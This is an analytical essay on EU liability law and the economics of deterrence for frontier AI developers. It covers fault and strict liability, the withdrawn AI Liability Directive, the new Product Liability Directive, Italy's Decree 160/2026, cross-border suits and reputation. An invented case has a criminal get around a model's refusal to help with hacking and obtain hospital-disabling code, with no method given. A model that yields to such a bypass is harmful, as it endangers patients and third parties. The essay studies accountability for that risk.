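# Whether Compensatory EU Liability Rules Could Deter Frontier AI Developers from Catastrophic Risk

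## Which EU rules decide who pays when an AI model causes harm?

Civil liability is the part of private law that decides when one person must compensate another for a loss. The victim, or someone acting for the victim, brings the case, and a defendant who loses pays the victim rather than paying a fine to the state. Most of this law in the European Union is national, but EU legislation harmonises certain parts of the 27 member states' rules, including manufacturers' liability for defective products. Courts generally award compensatory damages, which are meant only to restore the victim's position.

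Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leading models are generally systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models that have extra safety requirements under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, because of their capabilities or reach. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A catastrophic risk is a small chance of mass death or even human extinction, the collapse of essential services, or damage that no firm could pay for.

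European law makes a wrongdoer compensate a victim for their loss and, with few exceptions, pay nothing more. Does the prospect of paying compensation, with some help for victims in proving their case, give frontier developers a reason to prevent unlikely but very large disasters? That depends on which rules a victim could sue under, and there are two main kinds.

### Fault-based and strict liability

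Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if it failed to take the care the law required. Suppose a developer releases a coding agent although its own testers have seen it delete folders it was told to leave alone, and the agent then destroys a photographer's archive. The photographer has to prove that releasing the agent in that state was careless, that the archive is a loss the law compensates, and that the carelessness caused the loss. With AI, causation is often the hardest of these to prove. In the explanatory text of its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which never became law, the European Commission accepted that a victim may find it excessively difficult, if not impossible, to trace a specific output back to something a specific person did.

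Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careful. Suppose an AI model sets the dose of an insulin pump far too high and injures the patient. Even if the manufacturer followed every good practice in testing, it must pay if the patient shows that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Strict liability for products therefore covers only harm caused by a defect.

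Fault can be an awkward basis for AI claims. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, by the private-law scholar Mindy Duffourc, discusses medical AI systems whose workings nobody can easily interpret. Fault-based liability requires someone to be at fault, but when one of these systems injures a patient, it is often unclear who was at fault, or whether anyone was.

National law defines fault, causation and the losses a court will compensate, and the definitions differ greatly between countries. French law has a general clause requiring anyone whose fault damages another to repair the damage. German law lists protected interests (life, body, health, freedom, property and comparable rights), and a claimant whose loss falls outside the list needs another legal basis. So the same model failure could lead to compensation in France but not in Germany. The European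 Commission noted that all the national systems have some version of the reasonable-person standard. A national judge would therefore decide, after the event and possibly without precedent, what a careful frontier developer would have done.

### The AI Liability Directive, 2020 to 2025

The EU's attempt to change this began with a much stronger plan than the one the Commission eventually proposed. On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on claims against operators of AI systems. The resolution is summarised in the Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Parliament wanted operators of high-risk systems to face strict liability, according to its *AI liability directive*, a history of the legislative file.

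The Commission consulted for three months from October 2021 and received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most business respondents thought strict liability disproportionate. In its proposal of 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the Commission postponed the idea to a later review. One of its reasons was that AI products able to endanger the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market".

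The remaining proposal, a directive about proof, would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption (a fact the court takes as proven unless the defendant disproves it) that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI output, or the failure to produce one, that led to the damage. Member states would still have defined fault and compensable damage. Duffourc regards this as the proposal's main weakness because it left open how courts should identify fault in AI cases.

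Parliament suspended work on the proposed directive until the AI Act was finished, and the Commission sent a revised text in July 2024. That September, Parliament's research service published a study recommending that the directive be extended to general-purpose AI and turned into a wider regulation on software liability. In *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, an article for the law firm Bird & Bird, Paolo Sasdelli describes governments' diplomats as indifferent to the directive and reports doubts about whether the EU needed it when it was already extending product liability to software.

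On 11 February 2025 the Commission published its work programme for the year, which listed the proposal among those it planned to withdraw. The annex gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement", according to *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

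Some of the directive's supporters in Parliament rejected the explanation and blamed pressure from the technology industry. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, warned of a "Wild West". The announcement came just after the Paris AI summit, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked European regulation of AI. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an essay published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, allows that American opposition may have influenced the decision but observes that the proposal's prospects already looked poor before the summit. Governments had made little progress on it for more than two years, and Parliament itself was split. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. American pressure may therefore explain the timing of the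 withdrawal, but these earlier difficulties are enough to explain the decision itself.

The Commission formally approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025. Calls for a new liability act returned in 2026, but a victim who wants to sue a developer for carelessness relies on national law and any help its rules of evidence provide.

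### The new Product Liability Directive

The companion proposal of 2022 became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its principle of strict liability for defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions make this easier.

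The directive now expressly treats software as a product, whether it is installed on a device or supplied as a cloud service. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the beginning, list AI systems as examples and treat their providers as manufacturers. They do not mention general-purpose models, which the AI Act distinguishes from the systems built around them. A model behind a chat window still seems to be a product, though, and a model that another company builds into its own product would count as a component, whose manufacturer is also liable.

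The directive's exclusion of information also leaves room for dispute. The content of an e-book is not a product, and neither is mere source code. If a model gave someone workable instructions for a weapon, its developer might argue that information caused the harm. The victims would answer that the directive covers software that causes damage "through its execution", and that a model which composes instructions on request has little in common with a printed page. Courts have not yet faced this question.

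The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption matters for developers who publish their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The directive does apply if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is debatable whether a large company acts commercially when it gives weights away to attract customers to its other services, partly because supply free of charge can still be commercial. A business that builds a free model into a product it sells is itself liable for the model's defects.

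Only natural persons have a claim of their own under the directive. Their heirs, or an insurer that has already paid them, can take over the claim, and a representative body can sue on behalf of many victims at once. Companies, hospital trusts and cities must turn to national law, however large their losses. The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally.

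Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product may have to pay, and so may the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a firm that retrains and resells someone else's model. When several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them. If a third party also contributed, such as a hacker who exploited a vulnerability, the manufacturer of the defective product still owes the full amount. This last rule is probably among the directive's most important for models that criminals might misuse.

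Two exemptions narrow this liability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. If a model caused harm during training or testing in a California laboratory, for example, European victims would therefore be left with fault-based claims under national law. Some accounts of catastrophic risk place the danger at that stage. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. The defence could still matter a good deal for systems that their own makers understand poorly. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude it, or exclude it for particular categories of product on grounds of public interest.

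No contract or national law may limit what the manufacturer owes the victim. This is a real change for large disasters, because the 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could be no lower than 70 million ecus (the euro's forerunner), and Germany set its cap at €85 million.

### When the new rules begin

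The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old one still covers products placed on the market before that date. (Read literally, neither directive covers a product launched on the day itself, though a recital suggests that the new one does.) A model released in the summer of 2026 therefore stays under the old law, with its possible liability caps and long-running dispute over whether software is a product. It moves to the new rules only if it is substantially modified, which the directive says can happen through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so the old law should soon matter little for them.

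Member states must write a directive into their own law. They have until 9 December 2026 to do so for this one, and most are behind. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a survey that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland posted on 3 November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve others, including Poland, had started, and thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The firm describes the deadline as two months away, so its count may be some weeks older than the posting.

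If a member state transposes the directive late, victims cannot invoke it directly against a private company in the meantime. Courts there will apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows. Victims who lose out because of the delay may have to seek damages from the state.

### A European victim and an American developer

Most of the leading frontier developers are based in the United States, so a victim also needs to know where to sue and under whose law. The EU's Brussels I recast (Regulation 1215/2012) determines which courts can hear a case, and its Rome II regulation (Regulation 864/2007) determines which country's law governs a claim that does not arise from a contract.

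Brussels I recast mostly concerns defendants domiciled in the EU. Against a company domiciled elsewhere, each member state's courts apply their own national rules on jurisdiction, with a few exceptions. Under one exception, a consumer who has a contract with the company can sue over it in their home courts if the company directed its business to their country. A bystander without a contract depends on the national rules, which are often generous to claimants. German courts accept claims over wrongs committed in their district. The French Civil Code lets French nationals sue foreign defendants in French courts, and Brussels I recast extends this right to anyone domiciled in France.

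The product liability rules may offer an easier route. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and the new Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer's authorised representative liable for defects. If courts accept that a representative appointed under the AI Act also counts as one under the Directive, which seems likely but is untested, victims would have a defendant inside the EU. They could sue it where it is domiciled or, because the claim is in tort, where the damage occurred. They could also sue a European subsidiary that imports the model in either place.

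Under Rome II, the default governing law is that of the country where the damage occurs, as the European Commission put it in 2022. A special rule for product liability first applies the law of the country where the victim habitually lives, provided the product was marketed there. If a model on sale in Spain injures a Spanish resident in Spain, both rules lead to Spanish law, even if the developer is based in California. If the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that its product would be marketed in the victim's country, the law of the developer's home country applies instead, but a company that sells subscriptions across Europe could hardly rely on this exception.

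If a disaster struck many EU countries, victims would bring separate claims under different national laws. Victims in Spain would claim under Spanish law and victims in Poland under Polish law, with different rules on fault and the size of awards wherever the directive does not apply. Victims who won might still be unable to collect in the EU if the developer has too little property there to cover the judgment. They would then have to ask an American court to recognise it, and that court would decide mainly under its own state's law.

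## How could the prospect of paying damages prevent a catastrophe?

Courts award damages after the harm has happened, so damages can prevent a disaster only if a developer thinks about them beforehand. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to spend money on avoiding it, an effect economists call deterrence. In the basic theory, compensation is enough to deter without any added punishment, provided the company expects to compensate everyone it harms.

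A company's incentive to prevent a catastrophe depends on its expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the sum it would pay. A 1% chance each year of paying €10bn is an expected liability of €100m a year. A company that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if it costs less than the expected liability it removes.

### Where the theory comes from

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much of the mathematical work on this subject. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), he traces it to less formal writing by legal scholars, notably Guido Calabresi in 1970 and Richard Posner in 1972. Calabresi wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, some precautions are too expensive to be worth taking, and the law should put pressure on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the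 accident most cheaply. For an AI catastrophe this will usually be the developer, because members of the public can do almost nothing to protect themselves, but a company that makes DNA to order might stop a biological weapon more cheaply by screening its customers.

An American judge, Learned Hand, had already made a similar comparison. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

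B < P × L

Fifteen years earlier, Hand had decided a case about tugboats without working radio receivers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recounts that the lack of a receiver breached the duty of care, even though going without one was common practice, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its competitors lacked it too. Hand's formula does not bind European courts, but they commonly consider the danger of an activity and the cost of precautions when deciding what a reasonable person would have done.

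Shavell's model uses the same ingredients. Let x be the money a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

Spending on care should rise until the last euro reduces expected harm by one euro. In symbols, −p′(x)h = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the probability of harm from spending one more euro.

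Under strict liability, the company pays x for care and h whenever an accident happens, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h. It therefore chooses the level of care that is best for society. A fault rule leads to the same level if the court sets the standard of care there. A company that meets the standard owes nothing, so spending more would bring it no benefit, while spending less would expose it to liability. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with first showing, in 1973, that both rules produce the right amount of care.

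### A worked example

Suppose a developer could spend €200m a year on a safeguard, perhaps a larger team to detect and block people who try to use its model for attacks. The safeguard would cut the annual chance of a catastrophe that does €100bn of harm from 0.5% to 0.2%. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence.

The safeguard costs €200m a year and reduces expected harm by €300m a year, from €500m to €200m. Society is therefore €100m a year better off if the developer buys it.

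If the developer is strictly liable and would always pay in full, the safeguard also cuts its expected liability by €300m, so it buys the safeguard. But if it has only €50bn, it can lose no more than that in an accident that does €100bn of harm. The safeguard then cuts its expected liability by only 0.3% of €50bn, or €150m, so it would not buy it. If the developer has enough money to pay in full but courts would hold it liable in only one case in four, the reduction is €75m.

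If the law requires the safeguard and the developer pays damages only if it lacks one, buying the safeguard removes the developer's whole expected liability, even for accidents that happen despite it. This saves the developer €500m a year if it would pay damages in full, €250m if it has only €50bn to pay with, and €125m if courts would hold it liable in one case in four.

| What the developer would pay after an accident | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under a fault rule that requires the safeguard |
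|---|---|---|
| €100bn every time | €300m | €500m |
| €50bn every time, because it has no more | €150m | €250m |
| €100bn in one case out of four | €75m | €125m |

The developer buys the safeguard only if it cuts the damages the developer expects to pay by more than €200m. That requires assets of about €67bn under strict liability and €40bn under the fault rule. With assets between those amounts, the developer buys the safeguard under the fault rule but not under strict liability.

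*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why a fault rule can deter some companies better than strict liability. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages, so it ignores the part that nobody could collect. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100m deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. Under strict liability, taking care only makes it less likely that the utility will have to pay. Under a fault rule, taking care removes the liability altogether, which gives even a company that could pay for only part of the harm a stronger reason to do so. But if the company's assets are small enough, it will be careless under either rule.

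Neither rule leads the developer to buy the safeguard in the last row of the table. The fault rule looks better there too, but the comparison favours it by assuming that victims are equally likely to win under both rules, when they have more to prove in a fault case. If victims would win 70% of strict liability cases and only 30% of fault cases, the safeguard would save the developer €210m under strict liability and €150m under the fault rule, and only strict liability would lead the developer to buy it.

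### Paying only for avoidable accidents

The fault column also depends on the assumption that a careless developer pays for every accident, including those that the safeguard would not have stopped. But a careless defendant can normally escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add this defence to Shavell's model and find that most of the fault rule's advantage disappears.

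In the example, a careless developer faces a 0.5% chance of an accident, which the safeguard would cut to 0.2%. If the developer pays only for accidents the safeguard would have prevented, its expected liability without the safeguard is 0.3% of €100bn, or €300m. This falls to €150m if it has only €50bn to lose, or to €75m if it has €100bn to lose but a one-in-four chance of being held liable. Under strict liability, adopting the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected liability by the same amounts.

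However, a court deciding a single case cannot award three-fifths of the damages unless its law allows compensation in proportion to the probability of causation. Suppose the court knows that the safeguard would have prevented three in five such disasters, but has no evidence of whether it would have prevented this one. If the court must find causation more likely than not, the victims win every time and the developer's incentive returns to €500m. If it requires near certainty, the victims always lose and the incentive is zero. So the standard of proof may matter more here than the choice between fault and strict liability.

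Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also consider precautions that make an accident smaller rather than less likely. Suppose that an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from €100bn to €60bn, while the chance of an accident stays at 0.5% a year. The system is worth €200m a year to society, but nothing to a strictly liable developer with €50bn in assets, which would lose everything in either case. Limited assets can therefore discourage a developer from containing a disaster even more than from preventing one. This is a serious weakness of liability for AI, where developers can contain a failure by releasing a model in stages, limiting its access to other systems and preparing to shut it down.

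The prospect of bankruptcy can also encourage spending on safety. If an accident bankrupts a company, its earlier safety spending has cost it nothing, because that money would otherwise have gone to the victims. The abstract of *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply to Shavell, concludes that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than a fault rule. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. In the example, the developer has a 0.2% chance of effectively recovering the €200m it spends on safety, which is worth €400,000 a year.

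### Training fewer or less dangerous models

Besides deciding how carefully to run its business, a developer decides how much business to do, such as how many models to train, how capable to make them and how widely to release them. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), the main difference between strict liability and a fault rule is how they affect this second decision. Even a careful driver occasionally hits a pedestrian, and driving more miles makes this more likely. Under a fault rule, the careful driver pays nothing for these accidents and has no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, the driver pays for them and will skip trips that are not worth the risk.

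In the model, z is the amount of the activity and b(z) is the company's benefit from it. Under strict liability, the company expands the activity until the benefit of one more unit, b′(z), equals the cost of care, x, plus the expected harm that remains, p(x)h. Under a fault rule, it expands until b′(z) = x, without counting the remaining harm.

A model might earn its developer €300m a year before safety spending. The safeguard costs €200m a year and still leaves €200m a year of expected harm. Under the fault rule, the developer makes a profit of €100m a year and releases the model, while society as a whole loses €100m. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full would expect to lose €100m a year, so it would not release the model.

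This advantage of strict liability also depends on the developer's assets. A developer with only €50bn would release the model without the safeguard, because it would still expect to make €50m a year after an expected liability of €250m. Society would lose €200m a year. The fault rule works better with such a developer because the developer would at least buy the safeguard, but neither rule stops a release that should not happen.

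A court could in principle find that releasing a model at all was careless. Shavell explains that courts rarely reason this way because they would have to determine the right amount of an activity as well as the right way to do it. For AI, a judge would have to weigh a model's benefits to millions of users against a small chance of disaster, which is harder than checking whether the developer ran a standard test.

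The same difficulty affects any precaution that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. Reading the transcripts of safety tests closely may matter as much as running the tests, but a judge will find it much harder to assess years later. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to have the transcripts read carefully, because the developer pays if its staff miss something that leads to harm.

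Developers may sometimes take more care than a fault rule requires, because courts make mistakes about how careful a defendant was and a little extra care can be inexpensive protection against being wrongly found careless. Shavell shows that this leads companies to exceed the standard as long as the mistakes tend to be small. If nobody can predict what a court will require, as is nearly the case for frontier AI in Europe, the uncertainty could lead developers to take either more care or less.

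The new Product Liability Directive falls between negligence and strict liability, because it requires a defect but not carelessness. A model can cause a disaster without being defective, so the directive gives developers little reason to hold back a model that meets the expected standard of safety, even if releasing it adds some risk.

### The conditions for full deterrence

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's general formula adds the chance of escaping liability and the limit on what the company can pay. In a slightly simplified form, the company's expected cost is

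x + a × p(x) × min(t, h)

where a is the probability that a court holds it liable after an accident, t is what it can pay, and min(t, h) is the smaller of t and the harm. The incentive is right only if a is 1 and t is at least as large as h. Translated into what has to happen after a disaster, this gives four conditions, and a fifth concerns the people making the decision beforehand.

- The damages have to equal the harm. If the law recognises only part of the loss, the developer counts only that part. Money also cannot make up for a death to the person who died.
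- Someone has to sue. Shavell points out that victims compare their own costs with their own likely award, and ignore the effect of the case on everyone else's safety. If 20 million people each lose €500, the total is €10bn, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer for €500.
- The claimant has to be able to prove the case.
- The developer has to be able to pay. A developer that expects a government to rescue it may also treat its losses as capped.
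- Managers have to take remote losses seriously. A manager who stays for four years and refuses the safeguard saves the company €800m. There is a 98% chance that the accident will not happen during those years.

The shortfalls compound. If the law recognises €40bn of the €100bn and the victims have an even chance of winning, the safeguard saves a strictly liable developer only €60m a year. Assets of €50bn would not limit what the developer pays, because claims could not exceed €40bn. Damages above the victim's loss could offset a low chance of liability, but European courts seldom award them.

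The fifth condition is probably the hardest to change through liability law, because it concerns how companies make decisions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout lists several reasons to expect frontier developers to underweight catastrophic risk. They are racing for market share, many are young companies with optimistic founders, and rare disasters are easy to ignore when none has happened yet. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His points are plausible regardless, but they do not show how large the effect is.

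### Does reputation deter better?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study requested by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues that product liability has no measurable effect on how much companies invest in safety, whereas reputation has a strong one. Lawsuits are slow, expensive and unpredictable, but news of a dangerous product spreads at once and the company's share price falls before any victim sues.

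His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within a few months because of a design defect in its flight control system. Boeing's shares fell as the news spread, and the company had to correct the fault without waiting for a court. He also cites a US law that shielded makers of small aircraft from product liability claims, and reports that accident numbers were no different 20 years later. Finally, he notes that Americans bring tens of thousands of product liability cases a year, while courts in 25 EU countries heard 798 between 2000 and 2016. European products are surely not that much safer, so he concludes that the amount of litigation has little to do with safety.

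This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1994 US law bars claims only over aircraft at least 18 years old, so manufacturers remained liable for new ones. Bertolini himself credits strict safety regulation with some of the result. Comparing the continents is also difficult because many manufacturers sell the same designs in Europe and America, so the threat of American lawsuits may be making European products safer. Boeing's losses came partly from regulators grounding the aircraft around the world and from having to compensate airlines, not only from damage to its reputation.

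The best reply to Bertolini is that markets give sellers less reason to protect strangers than customers. In Shavell's model, a market can replace liability when the victims are customers who know how risky each seller is, because they add the expected harm to the price and choose the lowest total. The market works less well when customers know only the average risk. If diners cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. The market fails when the victims are strangers, because buyers have no reason of their own to pay for other people's safety.

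An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers. If the €100bn of harm in the example fell evenly on the EU's 450 million people, each would lose about €222. A perfectly informed customer thinking only of this loss would pay up to 67 cents more a year for the safeguard. Even with 100 million customers, the developer would collect only €67m, a third of what the safeguard costs. Real customers also can't tell from a chat window how well a company has tested its model.

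People punish companies for hurting strangers, and investors and staff may leave too, so reputation could still matter a great deal to very valuable developers. A company worth €1tn would buy the safeguard to protect its reputation if it expected the accident to cut its value by 7%. This is a serious point in Bertolini's favour, and it can hold even where victims would struggle to win in court. It is weaker for a company that the accident would bankrupt anyway, because its shareholders would lose their investment whatever happened to its reputation.

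Reputation is also a weak deterrent when the blame falls on a whole industry. Trout compares a major AI accident to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of nuclear power generally. If one developer's disaster turned the public against all of them, the careless company would bear only part of the reputational damage it caused, and careful companies would suffer for something they could not control. Each company would therefore have too little reason to protect their shared reputation.

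Bertolini acknowledges in a footnote the objection that reputational damage depends on the public finding out. Developers control most of the evidence about their own models, and a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to keep a dangerous test result quiet. Lawsuits can help because courts can order companies to hand over documents, and some of what is in them may reach the public and affect the company's reputation.

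## How much do evidentiary presumptions raise a developer's chance of being held liable?

Victims of an AI accident would usually have to prove things that only the developer knows. European lawmakers' two main tools for helping them are rebuttable presumptions and court orders to disclose documents. Both are meant to raise the chance that a court holds the developer liable.

An invented case makes it easier to compare the rules. In 2027 a criminal pays for access to a frontier developer's model, gets around its refusal to help with hacking, and has it write a program that shuts down an Italian hospital's network. The monitors in intensive care fail and a patient dies. The hospital, a public body, spends €30m rebuilding its systems. Weeks before the attack, a tester had warned the developer about the trick the criminal used, but the developer put off the fix to avoid delaying a launch, and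 nobody outside the company knows this.

The criminal has vanished, so the patient's widow and the hospital want to sue the developer. Under ordinary fault-based liability, they would have to prove that the developer was careless to postpone the fix, that the fix would have stopped the model from writing the program, and that the program caused their losses. Courts in continental Europe generally give claimants much less access to an opponent's files than American courts do.

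### What the AI Liability Directive would have offered

Article 3 of the European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. A victim could have asked for an order before suing if the company had already refused to provide the evidence and she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve evidence.

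The court could have ordered disclosure only of necessary and proportionate evidence, and would have had to consider the company's trade secrets. EU Law Analysis (2023), a legal blog, noted that the right to disclosure was not absolute. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order during a damages case, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

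The AI Act's high-risk category covers uses such as medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chat service does not fall into it just because the model is very capable. The widow would therefore have received no documents under Article 3, and the court could not have presumed fault from the developer's failure to provide them.

Article 4 dealt with the link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The court would have presumed this link if the claimant met three conditions:

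- She proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. Failing to file documents with an authority would not have been enough in a claim for physical injury.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the AI system's output.
- She proved that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, had led to the damage.

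Fault was defined more narrowly in claims against the provider of a high-risk system, where the claimant had to prove a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of problems. The provider could also avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for her to prove the link. In every case the defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

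The widow would still have had to prove that the model's program brought down the network and, without seeing the developer's files, that the developer was careless. The court would have presumed only that the fix would have stopped the model from writing the program.

The widow might not have had even that much help. According to the proposal's recitals, there was no need to cover damage caused by a human decision and act when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. That makes sense when a doctor follows a bad suggestion, but less so for misuse, where the difficult question is why the model helped the criminal at all. The widow could argue that a working program is more than advice, and her case would be stronger if an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. But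 if someone followed a model's instructions to make a biological weapon, the presumption would probably not have applied.

### Italy's Decree 160/2026

Italy now has a national law that does much of what the withdrawn directive would have done. The government sent a draft to parliament in June 2026 (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026), and the final version, Legislative Decree 160/2026, has been in force since 30 September 2026. Articles 16 to 20 make it easier to prove and collect on claims under existing law, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The decree does not create strict liability.

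A claimant can ask the court to order disclosure if they present facts that make the claim plausible, including a plausible link between the AI system's output and the damage. The order can cover the system's logs, risk management records, technical documentation and information about human oversight. If the opposing party refuses without a good reason to hand over documents that the AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If such a refusal concerns other evidence, the court may draw conclusions from it.

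The court presumes that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage unless the defendant disproves it. This goes further than the withdrawn directive, which would have presumed only the link between the fault and the AI system's output. But both Mondaq and Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026), an article on an Italian legal news site, describe the presumption as applying where the damage derives from the breach. Read literally, this would require the claimant to prove the causal link that the court is supposed to presume. Judges will probably require only proof of a breach and of damage that such a breach could plausibly cause.

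According to Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili*, companies can use these rules too, and the rules apply to both developers and businesses that use AI. So both the hospital and the widow could benefit. The widow could also sue in the court for the place where she lives.

Under Article 20, a prospective claimant can ask the company she blames whether it has liability insurance, and the company has 30 days to name the insurer and provide the policy details. She can then sue the insurer directly, up to the policy limit, as long as the company is also a party to the case. If the insurer is European, this could spare her from trying to enforce a judgment in the United States. But the insurer can rely on any defences under the policy that existed before the attack.

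It is unclear how far the decree applies to developers of general-purpose models. The published summaries refer to damage caused by an AI system, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system. A developer that runs its own chat service provides both the system and the model, so the widow's claim would probably qualify. If the criminal had used another company's product built on the model, the developer might be only a third party holding useful documents. A third party that refuses to disclose them faces a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

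It is also unclear whether the presumption covers breaches of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Mondaq's summary describes a breach of any AI Act obligation, which would include those duties. But the documents listed for disclosure are mainly those the Act requires for high-risk systems. According to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, parliament had also instructed the government to consider the Act's classification of AI systems when allocating the burden of proof. A court might therefore conclude that the presumption was designed with high-risk systems in mind.

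Under the broader reading, the presumption could for now matter more to frontier developers than to the makers of high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it.

Whether the presumption applies also depends on when the harm happens. If a developer releases a model without a safety evaluation that the AI Act requires and the model then injures someone, the presumption could apply even though the careless decision came before the release. If the harm happens while the model is still in training or internal testing, the claimant may have no breach to rely on, because the Act generally does not cover development work before a model reaches the market. The decree's criminal provisions cover missing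 safeguards during design and training, but only for high-risk systems.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, so the new Product Liability Directive's presumptions concern the defect and its link to the damage. Italy has transposed the directive, as Innovation Post's *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti* (2026) reports. The Italian decree applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An EU correction published in May 2026 changed the directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026", so it covers products launched on 9 December.

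Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This applies to every product, not just to high-risk AI systems. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with technical logs that few people outside the company could interpret. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

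- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk in question.
- The claimant shows that the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect. A broader rule applies if, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, its link to the damage, or both. The claimant then only has to show that what she cannot fully prove is likely, and the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

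The presumption for obvious malfunctions would probably not help the widow, because a model that writes a program on request is working much as designed. She might argue that the developer breached the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, but it is unclear whether courts would treat that duty as a mandatory product safety requirement. Her best argument is probably that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, because a known trick defeated its safeguards. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that the trick was discovered only after launch, because it still controlled the model and remains liable for a defect due to a missing update that was necessary for safety.

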